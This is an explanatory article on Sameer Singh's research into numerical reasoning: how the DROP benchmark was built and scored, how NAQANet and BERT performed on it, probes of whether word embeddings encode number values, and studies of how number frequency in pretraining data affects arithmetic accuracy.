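# Sameer Singh's work on numerical and discrete reasoning: the DROP benchmark and the numeracy probes

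## What was DROP built to test, and how was it built?

DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) is a reading test for computer systems. Each item pairs an English paragraph, often a report of an American football game or a history passage from Wikipedia, with a question that usually requires discrete reasoning, meaning exact operations such as counting, sorting, comparing, adding and subtracting. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) presented the test in *DROP* as a harder successor to tests on which systems had already matched people.

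Sameer Singh, one of the paper's six authors, is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Irvine. According to UC Irvine's profile *Sameer Singh*, he mainly studies the robustness and interpretability of systems that process language. He is also co-founder and chief technology officer of Spiffy, a start-up that builds AI for retailers, according to UC Irvine's *AI for Personalized Brand Engagement* (2025). Dheeru Dua, the first author, was his PhD student. Yizhong Wang was at Peking University, and Pradeep Dasigi, Gabriel Stanovsky and Matt Gardner worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. The project began when Gardner moved to Irvine and he and Singh looked for something to work on together. Singh described the wider aim in UC Irvine's *ICS Partnership with Allen Institute for AI Advances Machine Learning* (2019), saying, "Our high-level research goal is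 getting machines to read." Also in 2019, he co-wrote a second study, led by Eric Wallace and Wang, on whether the vectors that represent numbers in language models encode the numbers' values.

### Reading tests before DROP

In this field, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given passage. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) set the pattern for later datasets. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span, a stretch of consecutive words that the system copies from the passage. For example, one passage mentions water vapour "that falls under gravity", and the answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

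Systems improved quickly on SQuAD. The best system's *F1*, a score from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for sharing words with the correct answer, was 67.75 in August 2016 and had passed the human score of 91.22 by September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). On a second edition, which added questions that have no answer in the passage, systems passed the human score in only ten months.

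Meanwhile, other experiments had cast doubt on those scores. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one irrelevant sentence to the end of each passage. To write it, they replaced some of the question's words with opposites or closely related words, invented a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, and combined the two into a statement, which human workers then edited. One passage names John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. After the researchers added a sentence about a "Jeff Dean" in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a reading model called BiDAF changed its answer from Elway to Dean. Across sixteen models, the average F1 fell from 75 to 36. That figure overstates the harm a little because it uses the most damaging of up to five added sentences for each question. With a single sentence chosen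 at random, the strongest version of BiDAF still fell from 80.0 to 46.9, while human readers fell from 92.6 to 89.2.

The models seem to have learned to look for a stretch of text that resembled the question. A shallow heuristic, or shortcut, is a rule like this that often gives the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019), which Singh and Gardner co-wrote, studied a shortcut in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions were supposed to require facts from two separate paragraphs. The system receives those two paragraphs and eight others as distraction. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. The system is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that the bonobo was once called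 the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can answer without the paragraph about the reserve.

Min and colleagues built a model that scores each paragraph on its own and cannot combine two. It reached 67 F1, while the best system in their comparison had just under 70. On 200 questions, people scored 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 without one of the two they supposedly needed. When the team sorted 100 questions by hand, only 27 required both paragraphs. Replacing the eight distracting paragraphs with more tempting ones cut the model's score to about 47, but retraining on such paragraphs raised it to 60. A question with a complicated form can therefore still have a shortcut. However, the single-paragraph model did little better than chance on questions such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", where a reader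 needs both dates. DROP includes comparisons of this kind.

Shortcuts often come from the way people write the questions. An annotation artifact is a pattern that the writers leave in a dataset and that a shortcut can exploit. The term comes from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, who studied SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Workers saw a first sentence and had to write others that followed from it, contradicted it, or did neither. A simple classifier that was never given the first sentence still picked the right relation for 67% of the pairs, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label. Words such as "no" and "nobody" suggested a contradiction, generic words such as "animal" suggested a sentence that followed from the first, and a stated purpose or greater length suggested one that did neither. Even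 the most informative words were not very frequent, so Gururangan and colleagues concluded that workers had used a variety of rules of thumb, possibly to write quickly.

### The purpose of the arithmetic

DROP was built to test how well systems understand paragraphs, and it uses arithmetic to do so. DROP concedes that arithmetic adds a difficulty beyond reading, but defends it as a "necessary means to force more comprehensive passage understanding". One of its examples is "Who threw the longest touchdown pass?" To answer, a system has to find every touchdown pass in a game report, however it is worded, match each with its thrower and distance, and sort by distance. The sorting is trivial, so most of the difficulty is in finding every pass and crediting it to the right player.

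These questions were modeled on those in semantic parsing, the branch of language processing that translates a sentence into a formal query a computer can run on a database. An earlier dataset, WikiTableQuestions, has similar questions about tables, and Dua and colleagues remark that DROP would be largely the same test if each paragraph's contents were available as a table. A DROP system has to build that table, or something that serves the same purpose, from prose.

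The second aim of DROP was therefore to encourage systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs. Neural networks are good at recognising that two differently worded sentences report the same sort of event but are unreliable at exact calculation, while symbolic programs calculate exactly but need clean input. The authors hoped that a system that did well on DROP would use a neural network to provide the input for a symbolic program.

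The abstract in Dua and colleagues' conference record also claims that DROP's operations "remove the paraphrase-and-entity-typing shortcuts available in prior datasets". The paraphrase shortcut is to copy from the sentence that most resembles the question, as in the Jeff Dean case. The entity-typing shortcut is to pick the only candidate of the right kind, as with the bonobo. Another version of the abstract omits that phrase and claims only that DROP requires a more comprehensive understanding than earlier datasets. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since a dataset that removes two known shortcuts could still introduce new ones.

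The two versions also differ in size. The conference abstract lists 55,000 questions and a best score of 38.4 F1 for existing systems, while the other version of the paper has 96,567 questions and a best score of 32.7. The figures below are for the larger dataset.

### Passages, workers and a model in the loop

The team first searched Wikipedia for narrative passages with many numbers, because in pilot runs these were the easiest to write hard questions about. Summaries of National Football League games and history articles were the best sources, and the team added a sample of other passages with at least twenty numbers. This gave about 7,000 passages, typically around 200 words long.

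Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then wrote the questions. Each worker saw five passages and had to write at least twelve questions with answers, for five dollars a batch. A trained worker earned about ten dollars an hour. The job was at first open to anyone on the platform in the United States, and the team gradually narrowed the pool to people who had understood the task. Collecting and checking the data cost $60,000 in total.

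The instructions showed workers examples of five types of question: addition or subtraction, minimum or maximum, counting, selection, and comparison. Such examples help people write what the researchers want, but they also prompt people to write similar questions. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which Singh co-authored, models this problem in general terms, using a task with two possible answers in which no single word should favour either. When a writer drafts an example that pairs a certain word with the less expected answer, the writer discards it with probability *r* and starts again. Among the finished examples that contain the word, the expected answer then has a share of 1/(2 − *r*). This share is one half if there is no bias, and two thirds if the writer discards half of such drafts. It does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more questions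 in the same way does not reduce the skew. Gardner and colleagues name DROP among the datasets whose common patterns "ultimately derive from annotator instructions".

Workers could submit a question only if BiDAF, a reading model running in the background as they wrote, got it wrong. The team called this rule novel. BiDAF was no longer the best reading model in 2019, but the team chose it because it performed reasonably and was the easiest to run as a live service.

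Researchers disagree about whether a model should be involved in writing the questions, and some of DROP's makers have argued against it. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), a large group that includes Dua, Dasigi and Singh, decided to write new test questions without a model in the loop, because using one "can bias the data to the failures of a particular model". They cite DROP as a dataset that was built with one. The worry is that workers learn what makes BiDAF fail, which may not be what makes reading hard.

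In 2019, Dua and colleagues said they wanted the model "to teach crowd workers to avoid easy questions". Workers paid by the batch have a strong incentive to write quickly, as the SNLI pairs suggest, and rejecting an easy question instantly teaches them more clearly than a page of guidelines.

Both points have some merit, but the details of the rule favour the critics. BiDAF can only copy a span from the passage, and for 45% of DROP's training questions no span is the right answer. BiDAF was bound to fail on these questions however easy they were, so writers could satisfy the rule just by asking for a number that the passage does not contain. The rule also let in some simple lookup questions that BiDAF happened to get wrong. For example, one passage introduces "This Annual Financial Report" and then calls it "the AFR". Asked "What does AFR stand for?", BiDAF answered with a phrase about audit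 firms. The rule kept out questions that BiDAF could already answer, but it did little to ensure that the remaining questions were hard.

Workers had to answer their own questions with a span from the passage or question, a date, or a number. They could give a number only if the question stated the unit, as in "How many yards did Brady run?" These limits make automatic marking possible. About two thirds of the answers in the training set are numbers.

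For the development and test sets, other workers then gave at least two more answers to each question or marked it as invalid. The team removed the 0.7% of questions marked invalid. Agreement between workers was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for numbers, at 0.81, and lower for dates (0.65) and spans (0.62), perhaps because two people can mark the same answer with different boundaries.

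Finally, the team randomly split the dataset into 77,409 questions for training, 9,536 for development and 9,622 for testing. They split it by passage so that no passage used in training would appear in the test set.

### The questions and the scoring

Three of the examples that Dua and colleagues print, in shortened form, give an idea of the range:

| What the passage reports | Question | Operation | Right answer | BiDAF's answer |
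|---|---|---|---|---|
| A painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million | How many dollars above the estimate was the price? | Subtraction | 4300000 | $16.3 million |
| A king sailed to Castile in 1517 and travelled to Barcelona in May 1518 | Where did Charles travel to first, Castile or Barcelona? | Comparison | Castile | Aragon |
| Matt Prater kicks one field goal and John Kasay three, at various points in a game | Which kicker kicked the most field goals? | Counting and sorting | John Kasay | Matt Prater |

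In the first case, BiDAF found the right sentence but did nothing more with it. In the third, a system has to collect four events from across the report before it can count them.

The authors labelled a sample of 350 questions by hand. Subtraction occurs in 28.8% of them, selection in 19.4%, comparison in 18.2%, counting in 16.5%, and addition and sorting in 11.7% each. A question can have several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. Selection questions need not involve numbers; for example, one asks which of two named men was the professor who helped to produce a play. The printed examples of selection and comparison both name two candidates, and a system that guesses between them will be right half the time.

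The same sample suggests that DROP partly met its aim of forcing systems to read the whole paragraph. An average question depends on 2.18 separate spans of the passage, about 26 words apart, and a fifth of the questions need three or more. Answering such questions takes more than looking up one phrase, but a system can often do it without reading most of a 200-word passage.

DROP uses two scores adapted from SQuAD. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer after the scoring program removes articles and makes similar small adjustments. F1 combines precision (*P*), the proportion of the system's words that are in the reference answer, and recall (*R*), the proportion of the reference answer's words that the system gave, as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the reference is "Don Mueller" and the system answers "professor Don Mueller", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1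 is 80%, while exact match is 0. If workers supplied several reference answers, the system gets its highest score against any of them.

Dua and colleagues added their own rule that F1 is zero whenever the numbers in the answer and the reference disagree. If the reference is "39 yards" and the system answers "44 yards", one of the two words matches, so the answer would score 50 under SQuAD's F1 but scores 0 on DROP.

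## What could the systems of 2019 do on DROP, and where did they fail?

The best system of early 2019 scored about half as well on DROP as people did. Dua and colleagues trained a range of systems on the dataset and reported these F1 scores on its test questions:

| System | Test F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority guess | 1.4 |
| Passage only, without the question | 2.3 |
| Question only, without the passage | 8.6 |
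| Best semantic parser | 11.5 |
| BiDAF | 27.5 |
| BERT | 32.7 |
| NAQANet, the authors' own model | 47.0 |
| People | 96.4 |

The human score in the last row comes from the authors, who answered 560 of the test questions. They were experts, so typical readers might do worse.

The second and third rows show whether DROP has the kind of artifact that revealed so many answers in SNLI. A system that received only the question scored 8.6, so the wording of the workers' questions gave few clues to the answers. This does not rule out shortcuts that use the question and the passage together. After training on DROP itself, BiDAF answered about a quarter of the test questions exactly right, which is a little surprising because workers could submit only questions that BiDAF had gotten wrong.

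The semantic parser could query only tables, so the team generated one from each passage with automatic tools that break a sentence into a verb and its subject, object and so on. They tried three kinds of sentence analysis, and the parser did badly with all of them. It can count and sort perfectly, but only the rows in the table. If the tool misses one of four field goals, or records the kicker as "he" instead of by name, even a correct query gives the wrong answer.

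### BERT and the answer format

BERT, a language model that Google had pre-trained on large amounts of text, was the strongest of the systems designed for tests like SQuAD. It could answer only by copying a span from the passage. Its low score therefore mixes questions that it misread with questions that it had no means of answering. The results by type of answer, on the development set, help to separate the two:

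| Answer type | Share of questions | BERT's F1 | Contribution to BERT's total | NAQANet's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 61.9% | 14.8 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| Single span | 31.7% | 70.1 | 22.2 | 64.6 |
| Several spans | 4.8% | 25.0 | 1.2 | 17.1 |
| Date | 1.6% | 42.8 | 0.7 | 35.5 |
| All | 100% | | 33.3 | 49.2 |

Each contribution is the share multiplied by the F1, so for numbers it is 0.619 × 14.8 = 9.2. Two thirds of BERT's total came from the one third of questions that have a single span as their answer. BERT's F1 of 70.1 on those questions was higher than NAQANet's, but it was about 20 points below what the best systems had reached on SQuAD, where every answer is a span, so some of BERT's trouble with DROP was not due to the answer format.

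The same is true of the number questions, though here the format mattered much more. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *A Multi-Type Multi-Span Network for Reading Comprehension that Requires Discrete Reasoning*, found that 56.4% of the answers in the training set match some stretch of text. Spans and dates account for at most 38 of those points, which leaves at least 18 or so for numbers, or roughly 30% of all number questions. A system that copied the right text whenever the passage contained the answer would have scored about 30 or more on number questions, and BERT scored half that. The estimate is rough because some matches are accidental, as when a passage contains a "4" unrelated to the question whose answer is 4.

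Hu and colleagues also made a more direct comparison by keeping BERT as the reader and giving it the same kinds of output as NAQANet, which can count, add and subtract. The F1 score on the development set rose from 33.4 to 58.8, and a larger version of BERT reached 67.4, with 64.0 on number answers. Giving BERT more ways to answer therefore closed about 25 points of the 63-point gap between BERT and people. However, besides changing the answer format, the new outputs left the arithmetic to an ordinary program, which doesn't make calculation errors.

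### How NAQANet worked

NAQANet stands for "numerically augmented QANet". QANet was an existing model that answered by copying spans from the passage, and Dua and colleagues added three other ways to answer. The documentation of AllenNLP, the Allen Institute's software library, describes these additions as "some rudimentary numerical reasoning abilities".

The model first turns each word of the question and passage into a vector and adjusts these vectors to reflect the surrounding text. A number gets the same treatment as any other word at this stage, as Ran, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *NumNet*, pointed out. The result goes to four output branches:

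- The passage-span branch estimates how likely each word of the passage is to begin or end the answer.
- The question-span branch does the same for the words of the question, which is useful when the question names the candidates.
- The counting branch picks one of the ten numbers from 0 to 9. It does not list the things it counts.
- The arithmetic branch assigns a plus, a minus or a zero to every number in the passage, and a program adds up the result.

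Another component estimates which branch suits the question. At test time the model picks the most probable branch and gives that branch's best answer.

One of DROP's examples concerns James Douglas, a Scottish nobleman. The passage says that he married Elizabeth before 1543 and that in 1553 he succeeded to the title and estates of his father-in-law. The question is how many years after the marriage this happened. NAQANet can answer by giving 1553 a plus, 1543 a minus and any other number a zero, so that the program computes +1553 − 1543 = 10. BiDAF, which could only copy, answered "1553". (Strictly, the passage does not give the year of the marriage, so 10 is really a minimum.)

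The training data contain only the answer, 10, and nothing about how to get it. Dua and colleagues therefore had a program search for every derivation that leads to the right answer: matching spans, a matching count, and sums or differences of numbers in the passage. They then trained the model to make the total probability of these derivations as high as possible. This total is the marginal likelihood, and the quantity that training reduces is

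loss = −log Σ *P*(*d* | question, passage),

where the sum runs over all derivations *d* that give the right answer. The probability of an arithmetic derivation is the probability of the arithmetic branch multiplied by the probability of each sign. For James Douglas, that means a plus for 1553, a minus for 1543 and a zero for everything else.

The weakness of this method is that a wrong derivation can reach the right answer. Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, give the example of a question about a football report: how many yards longer was Rob Bironas's longest field goal than John Carney's only one? The answer is 40 − 36 = 4, but 41 − 37 (the lengths of a touchdown pass and a field goal) and 10 − 6 (the length of another pass and a number from the team's season record) also give 4. The counting branch can also output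 4 directly. A model that gives 60% of its probability to 41 − 37 has the same loss as one that gives 60% to 40 − 36, if neither gives any to the other derivations of 4.

Min and colleagues found an average of 8.2 derivations per number question, with a median of 3. They replaced the sum in the loss with a maximum, so that each training step reinforces only the derivation to which the model currently assigns the highest probability. Exact match on number questions rose only from 43.8 to 45.0 for a model much like NAQANet, but from 39.7 to 52.8 for a model based on BERT. The new method could in principle lock in a wrong derivation, but in a sample of 50 development questions that the team checked by hand, 92% of the right answers came from the right derivation.

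Other researchers kept the sum and had less trouble with it. In *Giving BERT a Calculator*, Andor, He and colleagues (2019) reported that 36% of the questions for which they found a derivation had more than one. By the end of training, their model typically assigned one of them a probability of 95–99%, though not necessarily the correct one.

### What the branches added, and what still went wrong

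Dua and colleagues added each branch to QANet separately to measure its value. QANet alone scored 28.4 on the test set. Question spans made little difference (28.2), counting raised the score to 32.8, and addition and subtraction raised it to 43.0. With all three branches, the score was 47.0. Most of the improvement came from the addition and subtraction branch, which combines a neural network with exact calculation. Dua and colleagues had hoped to encourage this kind of system.

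The team then looked at 100 of NAQANet's errors. Of these, 51 involved arithmetic, 30 counting, 23 domain knowledge or common sense, and 6 working out what a pronoun or similar phrase refers to. Forty involved more than one kind of reasoning. Since a program does the sums, an arithmetic error here means that the model chose the wrong numbers, signs or branch. Counting seems to have been a particular weakness, because it was involved in 30% of the errors but only about a sixth of DROP's questions.

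NAQANet also chooses the sign of each number separately, and the combination sometimes makes no sense. One passage says that Bangkok is home to 55,893 Chinese nationals and 48,341 people from Europe. Asked how many more Chinese than European nationals there are, NAQANet gave 55,893 a minus sign and used no other number, so it answered −55,893. Andor and colleagues avoided this by having their model choose an operation, such as a difference, together with its two numbers.

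NAQANet had no way to answer some questions. If a passage says that 22.5% of a population was German and the question asks what percentage was not, the answer is 100 − 22.5. NAQANet can use only numbers that appear in the passage, and 100 usually does not. When Andor and colleagues added "100 minus a number" to their model, its exact match on number answers rose from 65.8 to 80.3. Hu and colleagues' model, with the same addition, used it for 11.5% of the development questions and got 96.3% of those right. A system without this formula therefore looks much worse at reasoning than it is.

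### Comparisons and superlatives

*Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the second of Singh's two 2019 papers, first examines whether NAQANet has any grasp of the size of numbers. It sets aside the questions about addition, subtraction and counting, because answers to them could not show this.

Their example is a passage which says that Super Bowl XXXI took place in 1997 and Super Bowl XXXVII in 2003. The question is how many years apart they were. The model only has to put a plus on the number next to "XXXVII" and a minus on the number next to "XXXI". It can do this from the surrounding words, and it would do equally well if it had no information about which year is larger. For counting, it picks one of ten labels and need not read any number in the passage. What remains are comparisons and superlatives, which Wallace and colleagues picked out of the development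 set by matching words in the questions:

| Question type | Example | Number of questions | NAQANet's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or comparison | Which country is a bigger exporter, Brazil or Uruguay? | 477 | 89.0 |
| Other comparison | Which player had a touchdown longer than 20 yards? | 227 | 49.8 |
| Superlative, number answer | How many yards was the shortest field goal? | 475 | 69.2 |
| Superlative, span answer | Who kicked the longest field goal? | 380 | 66.3 |
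| All development questions | | 9,536 | 49.2 |

The score on superlative questions as a whole was 67.7. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the model "exhibits excellent numerical reasoning abilities". This was surprising because NAQANet has no component that represents the size of a number or compares two numbers, and its training data consist only of questions and answers. It must have learned some way of comparing numbers during its reading-comprehension training.

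The contrast between 89.0 and 49.2 somewhat overstates how well NAQANet compares numbers, though. The lower figure is an average that includes questions NAQANet could not answer, such as those about percentages. Guessing would also get half of the either-or questions right. Ran and colleagues describe a case in which an improved version, NAQANet+, gave the same answer when they changed "larger" to "smaller" in the question. One case is weak evidence against a score of 89, but a model may get one of the two questions right without comparing the numbers.

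The superlative questions are better evidence. One report mentions field goals of 33, 21, 53 and 24 yards, touchdown passes of 91 and 29 yards, a 1-yard run and an 80-yard punt return. Asked for the longest field goal, NAQANet correctly answered 53. It had to pick the largest of the four field goals and ignore two larger numbers, 91 and 80, that belong to other kinds of play.

### Changing the numbers

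Wallace and colleagues next changed the numbers in the passages. Multiplying every number in the football report by 13, for example, makes the field goals 429, 273, 689 and 312 yards long. The third is still the longest, so a reader who compares the numbers should have no difficulty. To keep the original answers valid, the team left the text alone and changed only the vectors inside the model, giving it the vector for 689 instead of the vector for 53. An answer counted as right if the model pointed to the same place in the passage as before.

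| Change to the numbers in the passage | F1, all questions | F1, superlatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 67.7 |
| Add a number from 1 to 20 | 47.7 | 64.1 |
| Add a number from 21 to 100 | 41.4 | 40.4 |
| Multiply by a number from 2 to 10 | 41.1 | 39.3 |
| Multiply by a number from 11 to 100 | 38.8 | 32.0 |
| Write 0 to 20 as words | 45.5 | 63.8 |
| Write 21 to 100 as words | 41.9 | 46.1 |

The largest multiplication goes up to 100 in the paper's table but up to 200 in its text. Either way, the score on superlatives fell by more than half. The scores for all questions are harder to interpret, because many don't depend on the size of numbers, and for some the change may alter the right answer. For example, if a question asks for a touchdown "longer than 20 yards" and only the numbers in the passage are multiplied, more touchdowns will qualify.

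Wallace and colleagues argue that NAQANet handles numbers well within the range of its training data but can fail to extrapolate beyond it. This is probably broadly right, but DROP also contains census passages with populations in the hundreds of thousands, so the model had already been trained on large numbers. It had rarely encountered them in football reports, which supply many of the superlative questions. A field goal of 689 yards is impossible, and the model may have learned to use typical distances to tell a field goal from a long pass. If so, part of the drop would come from failing to find the right numbers rather than failing to compare them. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

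The problem was largely fixable. The team retrained NAQANet with one altered copy of each passage, in which they multiplied the numbers by up to 10 and then added up to 20. They tested it on the original development set and on a "bigger" version, in which they multiplied the numbers by 11 to 20 and then added 21 to 40.

| F1 of NAQANet | Superlatives, original | Superlatives, bigger | Comparisons, original | Comparisons, bigger |
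|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 67.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 73.0 |
| With altered copies | 70.9 | 62.4 | 77.7 | 76.8 |

The score on superlatives with bigger numbers almost doubled, but the model had not necessarily learned a rule that works for numbers of any size. In the altered training copies, a 53-yard field goal could become as long as 550 yards, and in the bigger test set, a 21-yard field goal could be as short as 252 yards, so the two ranges overlap a good deal. Wallace and colleagues describe the method as a way to "turn extrapolation into interpolation".

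In the table, the bigger numbers lowered the normally trained model's score by 35 points on superlatives but only 3 on comparisons. This is odd, because if NAQANet answered both kinds of question by reading the sizes of numbers, and could not read the bigger ones properly, both scores should have fallen sharply. Perhaps comparing two numbers is easier than finding the largest of several. But some comparisons may not require the numbers at all. One DROP passage lists a population as 22.5% German, 13.1% Irish and 9.8% Italian, and a question asks whether the German or the Irish group is larger. When groups are listed from largest to smallest, as they are here, a system can find the larger one by choosing whichever comes first, even after the numbers are multiplied.

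## Do language models know the value of a number?

NAQANet could get information about the size of numbers only from its embeddings. An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a model uses to represent a word, a number or a piece of either. GloVe, one of NAQANet's two kinds of embedding, represents each word with a vector of 300 numbers, learned from the contexts in which words appear. It treats "23" like any other word and has no built-in rule that 23 is one more than 22.

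Wallace and colleagues used probes to test whether embeddings contain a number's value. A probe is a small model trained to predict a given property from embeddings. The embeddings usually stay fixed during this training, so any information the probe uses from them must already be there.

### Three tasks for a probe

Wallace and colleagues set three tasks:

- **List maximum:** The probe reads the embeddings of five numbers and picks the largest. The team chose numbers close to one another, because widely spread numbers would be easy to tell apart.
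- **Decoding:** The probe turns one embedding into a value. From the vector for "71" it should produce 71.0.
- **Addition:** The probe receives two embeddings and produces the sum. Its training data contain only the sums, so it has to work out the two values for itself.

For each task, the team shuffled the integers in a range, trained the probe on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. A probe that had only memorised a value for each training vector would fail, because none of the test numbers appeared in training. The published scores are averages over five shuffles.

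The comparison included GloVe and word2vec, which have one vector per word, and two language models. ELMo reads words character by character, while BERT divides less common words into pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,000. The team also trained small character networks together with the probe. As baselines they used random vectors and a character network with random settings and no training at all. These are some of the results for the range 0 to 999:

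| Embedding | List maximum, accuracy | Decoding, error | Addition, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.23 | 293 | 410 |
| GloVe | 0.78 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| ELMo | 0.88 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| BERT | 0.62 | 29.0 | 67.8 |
| Untrained character network | 0.87 | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| Trained character network | 0.93 | 4.9 | 7.8 |

The error is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the probe's answer and the true value. If the vectors contain no information, a probe does best by always answering with the middle of the range, about 500. Its error is then the standard deviation of the integers from 0 to 999, √((1000² − 1)/12) ≈ 289. For the sum of two such numbers, the error is 289 × √2 ≈ 408. Random vectors gave almost exactly these errors, and their accuracy on list maximum was close to the 0.20 expected from guessing among five numbers.

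BERT was the weakest of the pre-trained methods, and it fell further behind as the range of numbers widened. For numbers up to 9,999, its decoding error was 432, compared with 62 for ELMo. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the cause is BERT's use of sub-word pieces, because two numbers of similar value can be split very differently. For example, a system might split 1234 into "12" and "34" but 1235 into "123" and "5". This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of the splitting.

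The probe itself can also cause a low score. In one test, the team replaced the embedding with the number's value on a logarithmic scale. For numbers up to 9,999, the probe still had a decoding error of 276, worse than its 174 with GloVe. The input contained the answer, but training did not find a good way to use it.

All these tests used numbers inside the training range. When the team trained probes on lists of numbers from 0 to 150 and tested them on 151 to 200, accuracy fell to 0.21 for GloVe and 0.14 for BERT, about what guessing would give. A character LSTM, which reads a number digit by digit and was trained together with the probe, still reached 0.82. NAQANet had also struggled with larger numbers, and this result suggests that the problem was not limited to that model. Reading digits probably helps because the network saw the digits of "180" in training, whereas the GloVe probe never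 saw the vector for that number.

### Containing a value, learning it and using it

The untrained character network complicates the conclusion that training gives embeddings a sense of number. Its decoding error was lower than that of GloVe, ELMo or BERT, though it had never processed any text. Wallace and colleagues credit the network's design, which passes small filters over the digits. Even random filters give similar outputs for similar strings. The team also padded short numbers on the left so that each place value kept the same position, and the probe only had to learn the value of each digit in each place. The probe's success shows that a number's value can be recovered from the vector, but this may simply be because the vector preserves the number's spelling.

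This objection does not apply to GloVe, which has no access to the digits. Before training, its vectors for "71" and "72" are as unrelated as any two random vectors, so the drop in error from 293 to 13.8 must come from GloVe's training text. Training on DROP seems to have helped too. With only the character network from NAQANet, the decoding error was 5.3, roughly half that of the untrained network.

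A successful probe does not show that the model uses a number's value, because the probe is itself trained on labelled numbers and may rely on information that the model does not use. The stress test of NAQANet is better evidence that a model uses the value, because changing the vectors made the model's answers worse.

Small differences between the rows of the table mean little. In the notes to their code, Wallace, Wang and colleagues warn of "relatively high variance in the individual runs". A simplified version of the code gives somewhat different figures but similar trends. GloVe and ELMo are effectively tied on decoding, since their scores varied by about 3 and 2 points between shuffles. This variation is far too small to explain the difference between either of them and random vectors.

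### Common and rare numbers

Wallace and colleagues suggested tracing numeracy back to the training data. Singh and Gardner later studied a related question with Yasaman Razeghi and Robert Logan, also at Irvine. By then, language models could do some arithmetic through few-shot prompting, where the input includes a few solved examples and the model gets no further training. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, however often 23 and 24 occur in its training text. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi et al., 2022) tested this on three models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of English text.

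They counted how often every integer of up to six digits appears in the Pile, and how often pairs of terms appear within five words of each other. For the arithmetic questions they took first numbers below 100, all of them among the 200 most common numbers, and combined each with the numbers from 1 to 50. They then ranked the first numbers by frequency and calculated the performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

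GPT-J-6B, the largest of the three models, had these results:

| Task | Solved examples in the input | Accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 points |

A gap of 77.6 points means the model got at least 77.6% of the multiplications right for the most common numbers and at most 22.4% for the rarest. Extra examples barely changed the gap. Accuracy varied much less for addition. If accuracy rises with a number's frequency, GPT-J-6B got between 71% and 83% of the additions right for the rarest numbers.

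The gap (Δ) disappeared when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number. With 16 examples, the model got every question right. But a model that makes few errors cannot have a large gap, whatever its method. Even if all its errors fall in the rarest tenth, the gap is at most ten times the overall error rate.

Common numbers also differ from rare ones in ways that affect difficulty. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that small and round numbers dominate training text. These numbers are also easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues found a difference of more than 20 points between 24 and 23, which are almost the same size, but 24 has many more divisors and may appear in more worked examples. They acknowledge such possibilities and write, "We are not making a causal claim here." "Rare" is also relative, since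 even the rarest of these numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

A *Machine Learning Street Talk* summary on UC Irvine's website, introducing an interview with Razeghi and Singh, claims Razeghi showed that language models "only perform well on reasoning tasks because they memorize the dataset". That wording is the podcast's, not Singh's, and it goes much further than the evidence. In the experiment, models were more accurate on arithmetic and unit conversion when the numbers involved appeared more often in the training data. This did not show that memorising causes the right answers, or that nothing else does. Razeghi and colleagues concluded more narrowly that researchers should not credit a model with reasoning until they have checked the effect of its training data.

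Singh, Razeghi, Ivison and colleagues then tried changing the training. For *Backtracking Mathematical Reasoning of Language Models to the Pretraining Data* (2023), they trained the model Pythia 2.8B further on selected parts of the Pile, which it had already seen. Training on a part made up of school-level mathematics questions raised its accuracy on two-digit addition from 62% to 89%, even though the team had removed every test question they found there. Training on a random part made almost no difference. So the content of the training text does affect arithmetic, but the experiment did not vary how often particular numbers appeared. The same mathematics training lowered accuracy from 13.9% to zero on word problems that the model had to solve by writing out its steps.

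### Better probes for larger models

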